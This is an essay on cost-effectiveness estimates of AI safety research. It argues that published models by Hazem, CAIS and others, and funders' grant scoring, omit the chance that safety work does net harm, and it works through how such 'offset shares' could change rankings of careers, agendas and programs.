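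The range matters most if the odds are close to even. In a 2026 debate about whether AI safety work helps, Holden Karnofsky said the odds of doing good may be worse than 51 to 49. At 51 to 49, if the possible harm and benefit are the same size, harm cancels 96% of the expected benefit, about the same as the minimum implied by the AI fund's scores. A project that could lower or raise risk by 2 points would then lower it by 0.04 points on average. A much smaller project that could change risk by 0.1 points either way, with odds of 80 to 20, would lower it by 0.06 points on average. If the larger project's odds fell by one percentage point, to 50 to 50, its expected benefit would be zero.

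In the same debate, Elias Schmied listed ways that people trying to reduce AI risk can do harm. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk* thinks the way developers train current models constrains the models more than it gives them good values, and expects this to backfire. Plausible mechanisms like this are a reason to raise the upper end of the range. But the number of mechanisms is a poor guide to the odds of harm, because people who look only for ways to do harm will find more of them than people who also look for unexpected benefits, such as rivals copying a safety method.

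Christiano responds to worries about doing harm by arguing that achieving nothing is usually the larger concern. The 2023 defaults support this view, since the AI megaproject is 120 times as likely to have no effect as to do harm. Doubling its chance of having an effect would double its expected value, while eliminating the harm would raise it by only 15%. If harm were as large as the benefit, eliminating it would raise the expected value by 75%, still less than doubling. Eliminating harm becomes the better option when harm is more than about 1.17 times the benefit. Above 2.33 times, a greater chance of having an effect lowers the project's expected value.

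## Estimates that leave offsets out

Rethink Priorities at least gives each project some chance of doing harm. Several other published estimates of the value of AI safety work have no term for harm or for how others respond to it, which is equivalent to setting the offset share to zero.

### The value of a career in donations

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, April 2026) presents a calculator that estimates how much one new researcher lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, multiplies that by the number of people at stake, and works out how much money donated to GiveWell's charities would save as many lives. Hazem was a first-year university student choosing between AI safety research and a business career that would let him donate a lot of money.

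| Factor | Default | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A forecasting group, by mistake |
| Fall in that chance per doubling of research | 5% | A forum commenter's guess of 5–10% |
| The researcher's contribution | 1.7 of 15,000 researcher-years | Norwegian data on academic output, and AGI by 2033 |
| Share that nobody else would have contributed | 30% | His own judgment |
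| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth rates and guesses about other extinction risks |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $5,400 | GiveWell's figures, adjusted for AGI |

The third row is small because Hazem assumes that a safety career ends when AGI arrives. Someone who graduates in 2029 has 3.6 working years, and beginners produce less than the average researcher, so the career adds only 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000. That is about 0.00016 of a doubling, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly 8 millionths of its starting value. The fourth row is a replaceability discount of 70%. In the last row, Hazem raises GiveWell's cost per life saved from $4,000 because a donation achieves less if AGI is near. If AGI goes well, it would probably have saved the same child anyway, and if it goes badly, the child dies in the catastrophe.

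Hazem concluded that a researcher does as much good as someone who donates about $5.1 million a year. In May, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group's estimate of the risk was 25%, not 0.75%, and that the 2026 AGI forecast Hazem had cited didn't exist. Hazem added a correction, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. The published figures are also inconsistent. Multiplying the defaults in the table gives about $2.5 million a year, half the stated result. Cutting the 5% to 3% should lower the result by two-fifths, but he reports a drop to $1 million.

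None of the factors in the estimate can be negative, so no choice of inputs can make a safety career come out as harmful. The Samotsvety member thought that the corrected risk strengthened the case for safety work. With no offset it does, because it multiplies the result by 33. But if the offset share were above 1, the same correction would make the harm 33 times larger.

### The missing factor

In the comments, Michael Dickens said the biggest thing missing from the calculation was the possibility that safety research does net harm. He believes that much past safety research made AI easier to commercialize and so sped up its development, which was Habryka's complaint about RLHF. He also worries, with less confidence, that experiments on aligning current models crowd out long-term work that matters more for far more capable systems.

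These objections need separate terms, and either could raise the offset share above 1. Suppose a grant for experiments on current models draws a researcher away from long-term work that would have lowered risk twice as much as the experiments do. The offset share is then 2, even if the experiments don't speed up AI.

Yudkowsky went further and argued that an impact of zero is hard to achieve. In his view, worthless research does harm because it takes up attention, and exaggerated results encourage false hope. He didn't say how much harm, but even a small amount could cancel the expected benefit of a project that is unlikely to succeed. For example, a project that has a 10% chance of success and otherwise only distracts people breaks even if the distraction does one-ninth as much harm as success would do good.

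Hazem hadn't considered net harm before and suggested a way to include it. There might be a 90% chance that each doubling of research lowers AI risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises AI risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then

0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%

which is a fifth less than 10%. However, 8% is also more than the calculator's default of 5%. Someone who entered it as a correction for harm would raise the estimated value of a safety career by 60%, because the suggestion changed the size of the benefit at the same time. With 5% in both places, the expected reduction would be 4%, and $5.1 million would become about $4.1 million.

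The omission hardly affects the choice Dickens was trying to make. By his figures, someone who could donate $100,000 a year would do more good working in AI safety unless the offset share were above 0.98. Dickens thought a comparison with other work on the long-term future would be more useful. He also thought researchers should have done more theoretical work with no direct commercial use. A much smaller offset can change the choice between one safety agenda and another.

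### How two agendas change places

In an invented example, $10 million spent on a training agenda, which makes commercial models follow instructions more reliably, has a gross effect of 0.10 percentage points. The same money spent on a theory agenda, which studies how much more capable systems might fail, has a gross effect of 0.06 points. The training agenda ranks higher in an estimate with no offset term. The table shows the net effects for several pairs of offset shares.

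| Offset share, training | Offset share, theory | Net effect, training | Net effect, theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 points | 0.060 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.050 points | 0.030 points |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.070 points | 0.054 points |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.040 points | 0.054 points |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.020 points | 0.054 points |

Discounting both agendas by the same percentage leaves the training agenda ahead. The order reverses only if the training agenda loses a sufficiently larger share of its gross effect than the theory agenda does. If the theory agenda loses 10%, for example, it becomes the better choice once the training agenda loses more than 46%.

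The larger the original gap between two agendas, the more their offset shares must differ to reverse the ranking. Hazem advises acting on this kind of comparison only if one option looks at least five times as good as the other, which is a sensible precaution here. If the weaker agenda has no offset, a fivefold lead remains as long as the stronger agenda's offset share is below 0.8, but the training agenda's lead remains only if its share is below 0.4.

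### Dividing the credit among researchers

A short LessWrong estimate, made in a couple of hours, divides what the whole field might achieve by the number of researchers. In the low version, 10,000 people work for 20 years and produce a 1% chance of lowering extinction risk by 1%, so each saves about one life per year of work. In the middle version, 2,500 people work for five years and produce a 50% chance of a 5% reduction, so each saves a life about every five minutes. The author equates this with donating £62.5 million a year. The two results differ by a factor of about 25,000, but neither version allows for the possibility that the work does harm.

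A commenter asked whether most safety researchers work on product safety, and whether much of their research also advances capabilities or just makes AI easier to deploy. The author replied that some people's work is probably net negative, "but everyone seems to disagree on whose work exactly." The author added that anyone who thinks only 200 of the roughly 2,000 people in the field do worthwhile work could adjust the estimate.

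Dividing the same total by 200 useful researchers instead of 2,000 moves the estimate in the wrong direction, because it makes each one look ten times as valuable and subtracts nothing for the others. Suppose all the good comes from 200 researchers, who each contribute one unit, and 300 others each do half a unit of harm. The harm cancels 150 of the 200 units of benefit, an offset share of 0.75. People can subtract the 150 even if they disagree about who the 300 are. A newcomer who can't tell which group they will join should expect to contribute a quarter of what the estimate implies.

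### Models that stop at research

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, commissioned cost-effectiveness models for programs that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes the models for student programs, and a companion post covers a competition, a social event and a workshop for professionals. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

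For each participant, the modelers multiply the time spent on research by weights for the type of researcher, ability, the relevance of the topic, productivity, the chance of staying in AI and a discount for later work. They add this up over 60 years and subtract the total expected without the program. In the simplest example, a $200,000 program supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. Without the program, the undergraduates would work on topics with zero relevance. The program therefore produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million.

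The subtraction covers what participants would otherwise have done, but not how anyone else responds to them. In the published examples, someone who uses the training to build more capable AI has a relevance of zero at worst. If a quarter of the future scientists did this and their relevance were −1, the program would produce 5.8 research years instead of 11.6. The relevance weights could in principle already include such harm, since CAIS defines them by how much of one kind of research it would exchange for another, but readers can't separate the harm from the benefit. The models also have no separate parameter for the capability gains that Hendrycks, who advised on the models, wanted researchers to report.

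The sensitivity tests don't cover harm either. They vary wages, fixed costs, job prospects, the discount rate and relevance. Different plausible views on relevance can change a program's value by a factor of 1,000, far more than an offset share of 0.5 would. But offsets could still change how the programs rank, because they may differ from one program to the next, whereas disagreements about relevance that affect all the programs equally leave the ranking unchanged.

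| Program | Research years per $1 million | Offset share that would put it level with the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 | 0.50 |
| Funding a talented scientist for a year | 170 | 0.18 |
| A university student group | 140 | 0.75 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | 35 | 0.46 |
| A summer course in AI safety | 19 | 0.75 |
| The Atlas Fellowship for high school students | 4.7 | – |

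The last column assumes that the program in the next row has no offset. Funding a scientist ranks above the student group only if it loses less than about 18% more of its value to offsets. The stipends would have to lose almost 99% of their value to rank level with the Atlas Fellowship.

CAIS counted research years partly because estimating how much they reduce risk would require strong assumptions. That is a fair reason, and counting research years also makes the inputs easier to check. But developers and users respond to research after it is done, so a count of research years leaves out most of the offsets that could matter.

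### How funders treat possible harm

Some funders look for harm without calculating an offset. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, described its method in 2023. One manager studies each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, which was then 2.9. Managers mostly try to judge whether a grant will pass the threshold, and don't explicitly track its expected cost-effectiveness. The fund also says it will never support a project it believes is net harmful in expectation, however much money it has.

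An average can hide disagreement about the sign. A grant scored 5 by three managers and −3 by a fourth would average 3.0 and pass, while a grant scored 2.8 by all four would fail. That may be the right decision, but the average doesn't show that one manager expected harm.

ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* uses the same scale and is more specific about the dangers. The fund, which specializes in AI risk, tries to screen out grants that are too likely to do serious damage. It worries most about work that could significantly speed up AI progress and work that could encourage complacency by making dangerous AI look safe. The first is a capabilities externality and the second is a cause of risk compensation, but the fund publishes no numbers for either.

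A screen for net harm catches projects whose offset share might be above 1, but it doesn't help rank the projects that pass. The training agenda with an offset share of 0.6 would pass because it still reduces risk, and a manager who scored it by its gross effect would prefer it to the theory agenda.

Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, published criteria in its *Request for proposals* on AI governance that include an applicant's track record, cost-effectiveness and awareness of the project's risks. Staff weigh these criteria as a whole. In 2025, an advocate whose organization had been rejected by several funders argued that funders should instead award points for each written criterion and explain any exceptions. Such a system could easily include a separate score for expected offsets, which would at least show whether two managers disagreed about a project's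 benefits or about how people would respond to it.

Current practice may differ. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, has since started another fund for the same field (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026).

### Is an invented number better than none?

The best argument for leaving offsets out is that nobody has measured them. The 5% per doubling is already a guess, and multiplying it by a guessed offset share makes the result look more careful without adding information. *The impact you might have working on AI safety*, another model for individual researchers, calls its own assumptions "very strong, and wrong" and leaves open whether better ones would raise or lower the result. Each new parameter is also another chance to make a mistake, and a mistake in an offset share would be harder to catch because there is no measured value to check it against. Hazem's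 post had the wrong figure for catastrophe risk for almost six weeks, although anyone could have looked up the right one.

When Hazem proposed the 90% and 10%, Dickens, who had complained about the omission, replied that people shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid doing the same. He considered being able to explain this more important than adjusting the inputs, and he didn't ask for a number either. Such an explanation can show that two agendas differ, unlike a single probability of harm for the whole field.

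Two other defenses are weaker. One is that cautious inputs leave room for whatever the estimate omits. Hazem chose low values to find a minimum for the value of a safety career, but a low estimate of a benefit is a minimum only if the work does some good on balance. The other defense is that the stakes are too high for side effects to matter. In the one earlier career estimate Hazem had found, from 2022, the author originally wrote that harm from safety research was unlikely to outweigh the good. A commenter then listed ways the harm might be greater, such as giving decision makers a false sense of safety or spreading dangerous ideas. The author accepted this possibility but replied that, with so much at stake, the harm would have to be very large to outweigh the good. But research that brings a catastrophe closer endangers the same billions of people that other research protects, so high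 stakes increase the harm as much as the benefit.

Leaving out the offset term amounts to guessing that it is zero, which favors the work with the largest offsets. If an estimator has no idea which of two agendas provokes the stronger response, it is reasonable to assume the same offset share for both. But there are reasons to expect a bigger response to a method that improves a commercial product than to a theoretical paper, and an estimator who knows this and enters zero for both is ignoring evidence.

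Analysts can also account for offsets without making up a share, by publishing the share at which the decision would change. That share was 0.98 for the career choice, and 0.46 for the training agenda if the theory agenda lost a tenth of its effect. A funder then only has to judge whether the true share is likely to be above or below the published one.
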